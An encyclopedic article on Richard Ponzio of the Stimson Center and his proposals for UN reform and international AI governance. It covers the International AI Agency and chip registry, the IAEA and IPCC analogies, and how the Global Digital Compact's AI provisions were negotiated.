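# Richard Ponzio on UN reform and the global governance of AI

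## Ponzio's career and his path from UN reform to digital governance

Richard Ponzio directs the Global Governance, Justice & Security Program at the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington. He studies global governance, the rules and organisations, centred on the United Nations, that states use to deal with problems none can solve alone. For most of his career he focused on wars and their aftermath. Since 2023 he and his co-authors have also proposed international bodies for artificial intelligence, including an International AI Agency, and have followed the AI provisions that governments adopted at the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024.

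Ponzio worked for the UN from 1999 to 2009 in Afghanistan, Kosovo, Pakistan, Sierra Leone, the Solomon Islands and New York, according to the Stimson Center's biography. Much of this work was peacebuilding, which aims to keep countries from returning to war, and he wrote a book about it, *Democratic Peacebuilding* (2011). He then moved to the US State Department, where he started a network of peacebuilding organisations in the Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations. As a senior adviser in the office of the Special Representative for Afghanistan and Pakistan, he conceived and coordinated the New Silk Road initiative under Hillary Clinton and later John Kerry. The initiative was a plan to tie Afghanistan's economy to those of its neighbours. He next ran the Global Governance Program at The Hague Institute for Global Justice, a Dutch research institute, where he also directed the international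 commission that produced most of his later agenda. He has since worked at Stimson, the institute's partner in that commission.

Sources give different names for Ponzio's programme at Stimson. The Global Institute for Strategic Research, a Qatari institute where he is a senior associate fellow, calls it the "Global and Regional Governance Innovation Program" on its page *Dr. Richard Ponzio*. *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (Ponzio, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) and the staff list on Stimson's website use the older name, Global Governance, Justice & Security Program. Stimson's usage should settle the question, since it is his employer.

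### What the UN can change without amending its Charter

The UN Charter, the organization's 1945 founding treaty, is hard to amend. Two thirds of the member states must vote for an amendment in the General Assembly, and two thirds must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Adding seats to the Security Council requires an amendment, and governments have done this only once, in 1965, when the Council grew from eleven members to fifteen.

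New councils, panels and forums are much easier to create. The Charter lets the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, set up subsidiary bodies by ordinary resolution. The Assembly created the Human Rights Council this way in 2006, to replace a weaker Commission on Human Rights that had belonged to another UN organ, the Economic and Social Council. The Assembly can also adopt procedures for responding to the use of powers it cannot change. Durch, Larik and Ponzio (2025), in *Just Security and Global Governance*, point to a 2022 resolution, led by Liechtenstein, under which the Assembly's president must call a public debate within ten working days whenever a permanent member casts a veto, although the veto still stands.

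An Assembly resolution is the easy route, but outside the UN's budget and internal affairs it is only a recommendation, and a state that ignores it breaks no treaty. The same is true of the Pact for the Future, the list of 56 Actions that governments adopted at the 2024 summit. Durch and colleagues see some advantage in this, because the Assembly can update the non-binding Pact whenever enough governments agree. A treaty is legally binding, but only on the states that choose to join it.

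People debating AI often cite two existing organisations, which fall on opposite sides of this line. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had its own treaty since 1957. States that accept its safeguards declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check the declarations against records, measurements, seals and cameras. If the figures do not match, the agency's board can report the state to the Security Council. Ponzio and his co-authors compare their proposed AI agency to the IAEA.

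The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess climate science. Its authors, most of them unpaid volunteers, review published research, and governments then approve the summaries line by line. That approval gives the findings political weight, but the panel carries out no inspections and has no say over any country's emissions. The General Assembly could create a similar panel for AI by resolution, but it could not send inspectors into a company's data centre without the consent of the host state, normally given by treaty.

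### Just security and the 2015 Commission

The Commission on Global Security, Justice & Governance is usually known by the names of its co-chairs, former US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and former Nigerian foreign minister and senior UN official Ibrahim Gambari. They presented its report, *Confronting the Crisis of Global Governance*, in The Hague in June 2015, after more than a year of preparation and over twenty consultations, according to the Stimson Center's *16 June at the Peace Palace* (2015). Ponzio was the Commission's director, but the Commission made the recommendations as a body, and none can safely be attributed to him alone.

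The Commission's central idea was just security. Durch and colleagues define it as the view that a solution to a global problem must meet both security and justice concerns, without ranking one above the other, to have any prospect of lasting. This is a causal claim as well as a moral one. Their main example is the Security Council. As the Council looks less representative, it loses legitimacy and states rely less on the collective security system it is meant to run, which over time endangers everyone. They apply the same reasoning to Ukraine, where demands for credible security guarantees accompany calls for a "just peace".

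Durch, Larik and Ponzio turned the idea into an academic framework in *Just Security in an Undergoverned World* (2018), which they edited as a companion to the Commission's report. They wrote the introduction, the conceptual chapter and the conclusion together. They call the world "undergoverned" because trade, finance, disease and information cross borders more easily than the authority to manage them. They propose modernising global institutions, giving them proper mandates, and judging any reform by whether it serves both security and justice. Ponzio also wrote a chapter with Tom Buitelaar on how "smart coalitions", alliances of willing states with groups outside government, might negotiate such reforms.

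As a test, just security rules out both a purely military answer to a collapsing state and a fair settlement that nobody can enforce. It is less helpful when security and justice conflict, as they often do in digital policy. For example, monitoring that would catch more cyber-attackers also exposes everyone else's private messages, and a rule against privileging either concern doesn't settle how much of each to give up.

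### The cyber proposals and what became of them

The Commission proposed twelve reforms, according to IPS's news report *U.N. Panel Lays Out Vision of "Just Security"* (2015). It grouped its work under fragile states and violent conflict, climate and people, and the interconnected global economy. The best-known proposals did not involve computers. One would have turned the G20, a group of large economies, into a "G20+" with a small secretariat and formal ties to the UN and the financial institutions. Another would have upgraded the UN's Peacebuilding Commission to a council with more money and authority.

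On cyber security the Commission's ideas were practical and rather modest:

- regional cybercrime centres, linked in a global network, that would share technology and expertise with less capable states;
- international rosters of cybercrime experts on whom those states could draw;
- a worldwide campaign for "cyber hygiene", meaning safe everyday habits among ordinary internet users.

Six years later Ponzio's team made the same three proposals in the Stimson Center's *Beyond UN75* (2021), which suggests that governments had done little to adopt them. The team wrote that the police organisations Interpol and Europol had cybercrime divisions, but that globally coordinated efforts were still lacking. Many states could not enforce cybercrime laws or staff a computer emergency team. The team cited estimates that the cost of cybercrime had risen from $300 billion in 2013 to $945 billion in 2020,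 and it counted 130 major cyber-attacks in 2020, 68 of them by or against government officials or institutions.

Governments had made more progress in writing norms than in catching criminals. A UN expert group agreed on recommendations in 2015, and in March 2021 a working group open to all 193 member states unanimously adopted a report with norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. None of this was legally binding. The Stimson Center team found no major legal innovation since the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which fewer than seventy countries had joined. Russia and the United States had also backed rival UN processes. Russia promoted "cyber-sovereignty", in essence each state's control over its own networks, while the United States wanted to keep to earlier expert groups' recommendations.

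In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a new treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which will bind the states that ratify it. Like the Budapest Convention, it relies on national contact points that answer requests around the clock. It does not set up the regional centres that the Commission wanted.

In 2025, Durch and colleagues reviewed some of their earlier proposals, covering Security Council reform, the G20+ and peacebuilding but not their cyber proposals. The G20+ had come furthest. In 2021, UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a similar summit between the G20 and the UN every two years, and the Pact for the Future endorsed the idea. Durch and colleagues were "less sanguine" about peacebuilding, expecting the permanent members to guard their privileges. They were assessing their own work, though they reported disappointments as well as successes. A resemblance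 between a Stimson proposal and a UN text does not show that one led to the other.

### *Beyond UN75* and networked multilateralism

The 2021 report followed the structure of the UN75 Declaration, which member states adopted in September 2020 for the UN's 75th anniversary. The declaration contains twelve commitments, and the seventh is to improve digital cooperation. Ponzio's team reviewed each commitment and made proposals on it.

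Besides the three cyber proposals, the digital chapter made a new one, to expand broadband faster, above all in rural areas, and to support an initiative of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms. The team noted that about half of humanity was online in 2019, but the share was 86 percent in developed states and 27 percent in landlocked developing ones. During the pandemic, some 463 million schoolchildren could not get a proper remote education. On misinformation, the team suspected that social media companies had been slow to act because false content made money. In 2021 the chapter still offered no proposal on AI, which Durch and colleagues described as having been "coiling just out of public sight" in late 2019.

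The report's ideas on method have lasted longer than most of its digital proposals. In 2020 Guterres had called for a "networked multilateralism", with closer cooperation between the UN, the international financial institutions, regional organisations and trading blocs. In 2021 he called for an "inclusive" version that would also share power with civil society, business and local authorities. The Stimson Center team combined the two ideas and defended them on the grounds that power had spread beyond states. States remained the foundation, the team wrote, but the five largest American technology companies were together worth more than $7 trillion, more than Japan's annual output. Rules that those companies had no part in making would be hard to carry out. Campaigning groups had also already helped to shape the Paris climate agreement.

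The team made it a condition that partnerships with business be well designed and transparent. This matters a great deal because the companies with the knowledge and money to help are often the ones that new rules would restrain. The passage on misinformation illustrates the problem, since a firm that profits from false content has a conflict of interest in a campaign against it. The general argument for including everyone leaves open how much influence such a firm should have.

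One proposal in the report led towards the later work on AI. The team wanted a World Summit on Inclusive Global Governance in 2023, preceded by four two-week preparatory meetings on different continents and ending in a small number of measurable commitments. The UN held its Summit of the Future in September 2024, a year later than the team had proposed, and the summit's digital annex, the Global Digital Compact, contains the AI provisions that Ponzio has followed since. Stimson was one of several groups pressing for a summit, so it can take at most part of the credit. The team also did not foresee what the meeting would do for AI. The four main themes it proposed were peace, sustainable development, human rights and climate, and did not include technology. The link to digital policy came from the anniversary declaration. *A Global Digital Compact*, a policy brief from the Secretary-General,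 presented the compact as a way to carry out the declaration's digital commitment.

The cyber hygiene campaign, by contrast, did not carry over into Ponzio's AI proposals, which concern institutions that governments would create and have little to do with the habits of individual users. A publication list from the Global Governance Innovation Network, a research network that Ponzio co-directs, suggests that the change of subject is recent. Technology first appears in the title of one of the network's major reports in September 2024, and AI first appears in the title of a policy brief in March 2025, although the proposal for an AI agency dates from 2023.

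### Who writes the reports and who pays for them

Ponzio's solo writing is mostly about Afghanistan. His Project Syndicate author page, *Richard Ponzio*, has two commentaries. The first, which he wrote alone in 2021, argues that working with the Taliban might be the least bad way to avoid more violence. The second, a joint piece from March 2024, proposes new international institutions for AI and peacebuilding. All his pieces at *Just Security*, a legal and policy website unrelated to his concept of the same name, are joint.

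Teams wrote the Stimson reports. *Beyond UN75* names Ponzio as programme director, above a research team that includes William Durch as editor, Joris Larik as senior adviser and a group of graduate students from the New School in New York. Its chapters have no individual bylines. The 2026 report's six authors are Ponzio, Rebecca Snyder, Nudhara Yusuf, Mark Johnson, Peter Hoffman and Durch. Statements in either report are good evidence of what Ponzio was willing to publish under his direction, but weaker evidence of what he personally thinks.

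Qatar has paid for much of this work. In 2021 the Stimson Center thanked the Qatari state for its "generous financial support" of Ponzio's whole programme. Ponzio and colleagues name three funders for the 2026 report: Qatar, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund (an American foundation), and the Global Challenges Foundation (a Swedish foundation concerned with catastrophic risks). Stimson publishes a second report each September with the Doha Forum, a policy conference in Qatar, and the Global Institute for Strategic Research, where Ponzio has his fellowship. Qatar's UN ambassador, Alya Al-Thani, also co-led the negotiations on the UN75 Declaration with Sweden's ambassador, and *Beyond UN75* calls the declaration a "landmark".

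None of this suggests that a funder dictated a proposal, and the reports disclose their funding. A shared outlook is a more likely influence. The sponsors want the UN process to work, and so do the diplomats who co-host Stimson's events, including those of Germany, India and Namibia in March 2026. The 2026 report also tracks how their governments, among others, have followed through on the Pact. The reports are therefore most reliable on what governments agreed and when, which anyone can check against UN documents. Their judgements about momentum and political will deserve more caution.

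## The proposal for an International AI Agency

In spring 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three co-founders of the AI company OpenAI, proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for "superintelligence efforts", meaning work on AI far more capable than people. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Ponzio's team took up the comparison that September in the Stimson Center's *Future of International Cooperation Report 2023* (2023), which introduced the International AI Agency (IA2). Guterres had suggested a new UN office for AI, but the team wanted a full agency because a small office might lack the agility, capacity and authority to coordinate other bodies.

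The agency was part of the team's larger plan for governments to agree on a global regulatory framework for AI and related technologies. The framework would include common principles, safeguards backed by audits and reporting, and help for poorer countries that want to use AI for development. The agency would support this framework. An Intergovernmental Cyber and AI Panel would advise the agency, since officials knew much less about AI than the companies building it. The panel would include people from industry and research scientists, some of whom had warned about AI's dangers. It would write long reports and also answer governments' technical questions quickly.

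Project Syndicate published a shorter version of the proposal on 26 March 2024, and Diplomatic Courier reprinted it in April. Ponzio wrote the article with Mubarak Al-Kuwari, executive director of the Doha Forum, and Sultan Barakat, then director of the Global Institute for Strategic Research. They urged governments to go beyond the texts they were negotiating for the Summit of the Future. They expected resistance because of great-power rivalry and mistrust between richer and poorer countries, but they took hope from two recent declarations, from the G20 summit in New Delhi and the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. China and the United States signed both, which shows that rivals will sign general statements about AI. But neither declaration created an institution with powers over anyone, and agreeing to an agency that monitors their companies would be a much bigger step.

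In June 2024, *Global Governance Innovation Report 2024* (Ponzio, Yusuf and Larik, 2024) extended the agency's proposed mandate to trade in AI services and the use of AI in trade. It also added the World Trade Organization (WTO), the UN's trade and development body and the G20 to the institutions that the agency would advise. The agency would also have an AI Chip Registry, a record of where the most advanced AI chips go.

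### The 2024 design

The fullest version is in the Stimson Center's *Future of International Cooperation Report 2024* (2024), which Ponzio wrote with Nudhara Yusuf, Natika Kantaria and Henrietta Skareng. They gave the agency five functions:

- raising attention and money for AI regulation worldwide, for training and expertise in countries that lack them, and for wider access to AI;
- advising on AI and cyber initiatives in the General Assembly, the Security Council, the WTO and the G20;
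- monitoring, evaluating and reporting on AI companies' safeguards and on computing power, partly through the AI Chip Registry;
- coordinating member states, the WTO, the G20 and regional bodies so that AI helps development;
- coordinating the many existing initiatives on AI governance so that they share good practice and lessons learned.

Only the monitoring function resembles the work of IAEA inspectors. The team wrote that the agency would be "governing and regulating" AI, but none of the listed functions would let it inspect a data centre, license a model or penalise a company. The 2023 description of the monitoring function referred to safeguards "in compliance with an emerging international regulatory framework". The 2024 description omits that phrase, although the team still expected the agency to help develop such a framework. Until governments agree on one, the agency could describe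 what companies do but would have no common standard for judging it.

Ponzio's team did not specify whether a treaty or a General Assembly resolution would create the agency, or how its members would vote. A resolution would be enough for four of the five functions and for any monitoring that relies on public or volunteered information, but compulsory reporting by companies would need binding commitments from the states where they operate.

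Alongside the agency, the team proposed a scientific panel, modeled on the IPCC, to assess AI's effects on the world's social, economic, political and natural systems. The draft Global Digital Compact already provided for a panel. The team wanted the UN's planned Global Dialogue to consider making the panel a subsidiary of the agency, which would also provide its administrative support. The panel would draw on the work of several UN bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, and evaluate AI continually because the technology changes so fast. Continual evaluation fits poorly with the IPCC model, since a full IPCC assessment takes several years. The IPCC is also not a subsidiary of any body that makes climate policy. Scientists who relied on the AI agency for support might hesitate to report that its methods were failing.

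The third part, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would be a partnership between governments and companies to get advanced AI to countries that could not otherwise afford it. It would pool money from member states and development programmes, acquire or develop AI systems, and distribute them. Leading laboratories would provide the technology, while local businesses, charities and governments would explain what they needed and what prevented them from using it. The team took inspiration from GAVI, which pools donors' money to buy vaccines for poorer countries, and the Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. These are good models for raising money and bargaining with suppliers, but an AI system, unlike a vaccine once given, needs computing power and updates for as long as people use it. A supplier could also cut off access, so the terms of the contract would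 matter as much as the price.

The agency would connect the panel and the collaborative. The panel would supply evidence, the agency would use it for policy advice and monitoring, and the collaborative would deliver technology under the agency's supervision. If the panel found that medical AI systems performed badly in several African languages, for example, the agency could raise the problem with governments and companies, and the collaborative could pay for better systems. Ponzio's team considered this link to a policy body the main point of the collaborative, because similar networks already existed without such a link.

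The link also creates a conflict of interest, because the agency would report on the safeguards of companies whose technology the collaborative needed. The IAEA has faced a similar tension since its founding, since it both promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. However, its inspectors can rely on treaty rights.

### Ponzio's own case

Ponzio argued for the agency in an interview with the Brazilian news site Correio Sabiá on 2 October 2024, about ten days after the Summit of the Future. In the interview, titled *AI raises concerns for its potential to change the 'nature of warfare'*, he began with the danger of war. He said autonomous technology could change how countries fight and "could become terrifying very quickly" if they applied it to weapons of mass destruction. A month earlier, his team had named nuclear command and control, early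 warning and missile delivery among the areas that AI affects.

The remedies Ponzio proposed were the agency, which he compared to the IAEA, and a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which can identify and attack targets without direct human intervention. In 2023 his team had suggested that such a treaty require "digital advocates", software that builds the laws of war into the weapon. This would matter most when a weapon continues its mission after losing contact with its operators. The team reasoned that states would probably refuse to share a weapon's source code but might share information about this component. The 2024 version called for negotiations in the General Assembly and for limiting autonomous weapons to the kinds of target that remotely piloted weapons may attack.

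The treaty addresses Ponzio's fear about war more directly than the agency does. The agency would monitor industry, and none of its five functions involves verifying what armies do. IAEA safeguards have the same gap, since they do not cover the weapons programmes of the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers.

Ponzio's argument about fairness is a better case for the agency itself. He cited the AI Advisory Body's finding that 118 countries took part in none of the seven main international forums on AI, which a few powerful countries dominated. He wanted inclusive institutions that would avoid "the mistakes we made when we established the Security Council in 1945", and he warned that mistakes made now would take decades to undo. His team had drawn the same comparison in 2023, so the view is clearly both his and theirs. It also applies the just-security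 argument about the Council's legitimacy to AI.

The nuclear precedent fits this argument awkwardly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is the basis for much of the IAEA's inspection work, allows the five states with Security Council vetoes to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other party to the treaty. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would repeat the exclusion Ponzio warns against, but one that treated all countries alike would have to persuade the United States and China to accept the same monitoring as everyone else.

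### Where the comparison with the IAEA breaks down

Ponzio's team admitted in both 2023 and 2024 that the comparison is imperfect. Nuclear material gives off radiation, and the IAEA can put sensors and cameras in the facilities that handle it. Inspectors usually know if a state blocks this equipment, so missing data is also a warning. AI has no "clear physical marker", in the team's words. A company can train a model in an ordinary-looking data centre without anyone outside knowing that it has broken a rule.

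Non-proliferation is also harder to define for AI. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. No comparable quantity separates a safe model from a dangerous one, and the same model may help one user design a medicine and another design a poison. Models can also be copied, a difficulty the team did not discuss. When someone takes plutonium, an inspector can check the inventory and find that some is missing, but a company still has the original after someone takes a copy of its model, so the same check would find nothing missing.

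The team added the "black-box problem", in which people can see an AI system's inputs and outputs without fully understanding how it reached its answer. Even with full access to a model, an inspector would therefore not learn everything about how it might behave. The 2024 report assigns the problem to the agency but offers no method for solving it.

The comparison still gives some support for an independent technical body with permanent staff, which governments can trust more than they trust one another. It gives much less support to the hope that such a body could verify compliance. To do that, the agency would need something physical to count, and the 2024 proposals chose chips.

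### What a chip registry could reveal

In June 2024, Ponzio and his co-authors gave two reasons for starting with chips: computing hardware is easier to quantify than human talent, and the supply chain for the most advanced chips is highly concentrated. A registry could therefore collect a great deal of information from a few manufacturers. It would track new, cutting-edge chips on their way to AI supercomputers, at a time when countries had no standard way to measure their total AI computing capacity. Ponzio and his co-authors noted that governments were already using controls on computing to regulate AI, through export controls on chips and rules that require companies to report models above a certain amount of computing.

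With accurate records, the agency could estimate the largest model an owner was able to train. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Running at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, three times the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose a systemic risk. A registry could also show that a country was building up capacity much faster than it had declared, or that a shipment had never reached its stated buyer.

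The estimate is only an upper limit. A list of owners does not show whether the chips are training a new model, serving customers or standing idle. Many developers rent computing power, so the owner and the user are often different companies. The registry would omit chips sold before it began, as well as smuggled chips unless someone noticed the discrepancy. The same number of chips produces better models each year as training methods improve, so any fixed limit would need regular revision. Once a model is finished, a thief or a paying customer can run a copy on far fewer chips than its training required.

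Above all, a registry would not show what safeguards companies have in place, which is the other half of what the agency would monitor. Two companies with the same hardware would have identical entries even if one were careful and the other reckless.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a scheme that would fill some of these gaps. National regulators would set rules according to the amount of computing involved. These could include risk assessments, advance approval and reports on how data centres use their machines. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor the national systems, and a Secure Chips Agreement would control the spread of advanced chips much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear weapons. Ponzio's registry lacks such usage reports, which would connect the hardware to what people do with it but would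 also require companies to disclose much more sensitive information.

Because supply is concentrated, the agency would need reports from only a few firms to maintain the registry, but the governments of the countries where those firms operate could end the system by telling them to stop reporting. Ponzio and his co-authors acknowledged that governing AI through computing power poses risks to privacy and could centralise power, though they thought some centralisation might make regulation easier.

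### One agency or many institutions

A few weeks after Ponzio's team first proposed a global AI agency, Nabil (2023) opposed the idea in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*. He argued that AI raises different problems in different fields and that no single regulator is likely to handle them all well. He added that an agency with a very broad mandate would struggle to manage members with competing strategic priorities and political values. He wanted the UN to update its existing institutions instead. The National Taxpayers Union's *Letter to the UN Secretary-General's Tech Envoy* makes a similar case and recommends that the UN concentrate on arms control and technical standards, where it has long experience.

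This objection applies only partly to Ponzio's design, because the agency would mostly advise and coordinate bodies that keep their own powers, such as the WTO on trade and UNESCO on education. Nabil's warning about breadth is harder to answer. Between September 2023 and September 2024, the team added trade and chips to the agency's proposed tasks, which already included company safeguards and development. The team also wanted it to help countries fight AI-enabled disinformation. A body with so many tasks needs either a large budget or a strict order of priority, and the team provided neither. The two sides are closer on weapons, since a treaty on autonomous weapons is the sort of arms control that the letter recommends.

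The Carnegie paper is more of a forecast than an objection. It predicts a "regime complex", an untidy collection of institutions with different and sometimes overlapping jobs, because no single body is likely to win control of the whole field. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* compares the centralised alternative to an international traffic cop. Ponzio's team wrote that if the collection is left as it is, companies and countries can go "forum shopping", choosing whichever set of rules suits them best. The agency's coordinating functions presuppose that many institutions will continue to exist, so the agency could still be useful if Carnegie's forecast is right. It would then be one institution among many, with no authority to make the others follow its lead.

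In the interview, Ponzio also raised the fear that giving any multilateral institution too strong a mandate "could stifle innovation and progress". He answered that AI has immense capabilities if people monitor and use it well, and that some countries and companies will develop it whatever anyone does. He compared it to globalisation, which he thinks governments should manage better rather than try to avoid. This is a good reply to someone who wants to ban AI, but it does less to reassure a company worried about delay, since a badly run regulator can slow useful products without stopping dangerous ones. The agency's design is more reassuring, because an agency that cannot license or block a model can hardly delay one, and its main burden on companies would be reporting. However, it would also have limited power to act against a company that ignored it.

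Bayer (2025) proposes a narrower body. Her International AI Governance Organisation would deal only with catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems, including AI that acts autonomously and the misuse of AI by rogue actors. She argues that governments could agree on a shared security threat more easily than on disputed ethical values. Her proposal answers Nabil's complaint about vague mandates better than Ponzio's does. But Bayer wants the European Union to lead the organisation because of its regulatory record and credibility, while Ponzio starts from the 118 countries outside the existing forums. Many of these countries care more about access to AI than about its worst risks. They would have little reason to join a body that dealt only with those risks, whereas Ponzio's collaborative would at least give them something in return.

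### The agency after 2024

Ponzio still supported the agency in August 2025. In *Embracing the Innovation Imperative* (2025), published by Inter Press Service, he, Al-Kuwari and Mohamed Ali Chihi, who by then headed the Qatari institute, repeated the three-part design. They addressed it to diplomats negotiating the UN's new scientific panel, in talks led by Spain and Costa Rica, and again suggested placing the panel under the agency. The article includes the monitoring of industry safeguards but does not mention the chip registry or computing power, perhaps because it condenses a long report into a short opinion piece.

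The agency is less prominent in the reports that followed. *Future of International Cooperation Report 2025* (Ponzio, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) turned to justice in politics, the economy and the environment. Its list of abbreviations omits IA2, which was listed in 2023 and 2024, and none of its chapter or section headings refers to the agency. The other annual series also changed subject, to environmental governance in the Stimson Center's *Global Governance Innovation Report 2025* (2025) and to peace and security in the 2026 report by Ponzio and colleagues. The 2026 report's page on AI, under Action 30 of the Pact for the Future, does not mention the agency. This is poor evidence that Ponzio has changed his mind, because the page is about carrying out the Pact, which never provided for an agency.

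## The Summit of the Future and the Global Digital Compact

Ponzio and his colleagues began campaigning for an ambitious Summit of the Future two years before it met. Their 2022 report *Road to 2023*, written when the UN still expected to hold the summit in 2023, dealt with the Pact for the Future. In September 2022, he and Joris Larik also wrote about the summit for the website *Just Security*. Stimson started the Global Governance Innovation Report fifteen months before the summit, and in its June 2024 edition Ponzio and colleagues wrote that they wanted to encourage more ambition in the negotiations.

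AI became part of this campaign late, with the September 2023 report that proposed the International AI Agency. According to the Stimson Center, the team then took part in expert discussions of AI governance at the Paris Peace Forum in November and the Doha Forum in December.

### The Nairobi conference and its AI coalition

Stimson was most visible at the UN Civil Society Conference in Nairobi on 9 and 10 May 2024. Nudhara Yusuf, Ponzio's co-author, who coordinates the research network he co-directs, co-chaired the conference. It was the first of the UN's 69 civil society conferences to be explicitly linked to a negotiation between governments. The organisers had nine weeks to prepare. The United Nations' *Impact for the Future Outcome Package* records 2,158 civil society representatives and 317 government officials. Nearly three quarters of the civil society participants were African, and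 only 2.5 percent came from the private sector.

The conference launched twenty "ImPact Coalitions", self-organised groups of campaigners, experts, companies and sympathetic governments. Each would promote particular reforms before the summit and help carry them out afterwards. One dealt with AI and cyber technology. Ponzio and colleagues wrote that it should win support from companies, take the AI Advisory Body's ideas to other conferences, and work towards a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026. They also wanted it to prepare for "something akin to" their proposed agency and for a scientific panel modelled on the IPCC. The aims they described were close to Stimson's own. In September the research network presented the coalition at a 75-minute session at UN headquarters, listed in the UNGA Guide.

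There is much less evidence that any of this changed the text. On a podcast page, the Stimson Center credits the conference with "a pivotal role in shaping civil society's contributions" to the summit. That may be true, but *How Inclusive Is the Pact for the Future?* (2024), The Global Observatory's interview with Yusuf, points out in its introduction that governments negotiated the Pact and its annexes.

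The dates also make a large effect on the AI provisions less likely. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft*, dated 1 April 2024, provided for a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI five weeks before the Nairobi meeting. Stimson had suggested a panel in September 2023, so its reports could have had some earlier influence. But Canada and France had announced plans in 2018 for an IPCC-style panel on AI, and the AI Advisory Body was also proposing a panel. The drafters could have taken the idea from any of them.

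### American opposition to the April draft

Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations on the Compact. Under their April draft, the panel would report every six months and give early warning of risks. The dialogue would include experts from government AI safety institutes, among others. A fund for AI and other new technologies would start in 2025 with a target of $100 million, and the UN would have an office for digital technology. The draft also recognised "the central role of the UN" in supporting international AI governance.

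In *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, an article for the development news site Devex, Lynch (2024) reported that the United States had sent other governments a confidential paper opposing much of this. In it, the United States called any proposals for "new processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms" premature. It was responding to the AI Advisory Body, which had published an interim report and, at a briefing on 25 March, proposed several new institutions and a $10 billion fund.

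US officials argued that nobody had yet shown what existing UN agencies could not do. For example, the Food and Agriculture Organization could study AI and food security, and the World Meteorological Organization AI in weather forecasting. They warned that a scientific panel might fail to reach consensus on technical questions and so do more harm than good, and that a new dialogue could duplicate the Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and campaigners already met. They also said the UN should not be at the centre of international work on AI, but accepted that it had a unique role in building consensus. In March they had led a General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, with more than 120 co-sponsors.

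China took the opposite position. One of its diplomats said the UN should be "the main channel for AI governance", in a process that member states controlled. Some civil society groups feared that China and Russia would use such a process to extend state control over the internet. The UN was also divided internally. Lynch's diplomatic sources said the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO believed they were already doing what the Secretary-General's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, was proposing.

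The United States had good reason to ask what a new body would add, but it was also defending a favourable position. Most of the leading AI companies were American, and the country belonged to the smaller forums that were writing the first international principles.

### What governments agreed on AI

The UN General Assembly adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote on 22 September 2024, according to the record for *The Pact for the Future* (2024). The United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) contains the full text of the Compact, whose fifth objective covers AI. The objective's opening paragraphs call for a "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach" in which all countries, especially developing ones, have full and equal representation. Governments also agreed to promote transparency, accountability and human oversight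 of AI systems.

Governments commit in paragraph 56 to create the two new institutions. The Scientific Panel, in part (a), will be established "within the United Nations", with members from many disciplines and a balance of regions. It is to promote scientific understanding by assessing AI's impact, risks and opportunities, and to draw on existing research. The Global Dialogue, in part (b), will involve governments and "all relevant stakeholders" and take place alongside existing UN meetings.

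In the next paragraph, governments asked the Assembly's president to appoint two diplomats, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, to lead later negotiations on how both bodies would work. In the remaining paragraphs, they encouraged common technical standards, training, and access to data and computing power for poorer countries. They also asked the Secretary-General for ideas about voluntary funding.

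The text left out most of what a working institution needs:

- the number of experts on the panel, and who would choose them;
- how often the panel would report, and whether it could see information that companies keep private;
- how often the dialogue would meet, and whether it could adopt anything;
- who would pay for either body.

Governments settled the terms of reference eleven months later, in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Compact does not cover military AI. The resolution describes the Compact as applying to "the non-military domain", and the Pact deals with military AI separately, in Action 27 on new and emerging technologies.

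The final September text is weaker than the April draft in several places. The UN's "central" role became an "important" one. The final text drops the six-monthly reports, the early warnings and the $100 million target, and the dialogue is no longer annual. Governments' opportunity to "establish the foundations" of international AI governance became an opportunity to "advance" it in ways that complement other efforts. These changes suited the United States, though other governments may have wanted them too. But the United States did not get its main wish, since the final text kept both the panel and the dialogue.

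### What Stimson asked for and what it got

In June 2024, Ponzio and colleagues wrote that the Compact and the Pact's technology chapter "should consider" an agile international agency such as IA2. The team's September report came too late to affect the negotiations much, but it shows what Stimson still wanted when the talks ended.

| What Ponzio's teams wanted | What governments adopted | Result |
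|---|---|---|
| An International AI Agency | No agency | Left out |
| A scientific panel modelled on the IPCC | A Scientific Panel, with its working rules undecided | Adopted in outline |
| Advice from the panel on AI principles and regulation | Assessments of impact, risk and opportunity | Weakened |
| Monitoring of companies' safeguards, and a chip registry | General support for transparency and accountability | Left out |
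| A public-private partnership to give poorer countries access to advanced AI | Encouragement for partnerships, and a request for voluntary funding options | Weakened |
| A body to coordinate work on AI across institutions | A request for a proposal on a UN digital office | Weakened |
| A binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2026 | Further talks under the Pact, with no decision on whether the result would bind anyone | Weakened |
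| A high-level review of the Compact in 2025–2026 | A review in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027 | Delayed |

Governments were willing to study AI, discuss it and help poorer countries use it, but they gave no UN body the task of monitoring companies. For example, Ponzio's team wanted the agency to measure who had computing power, whereas the Compact treats it only as something developing countries need more of.

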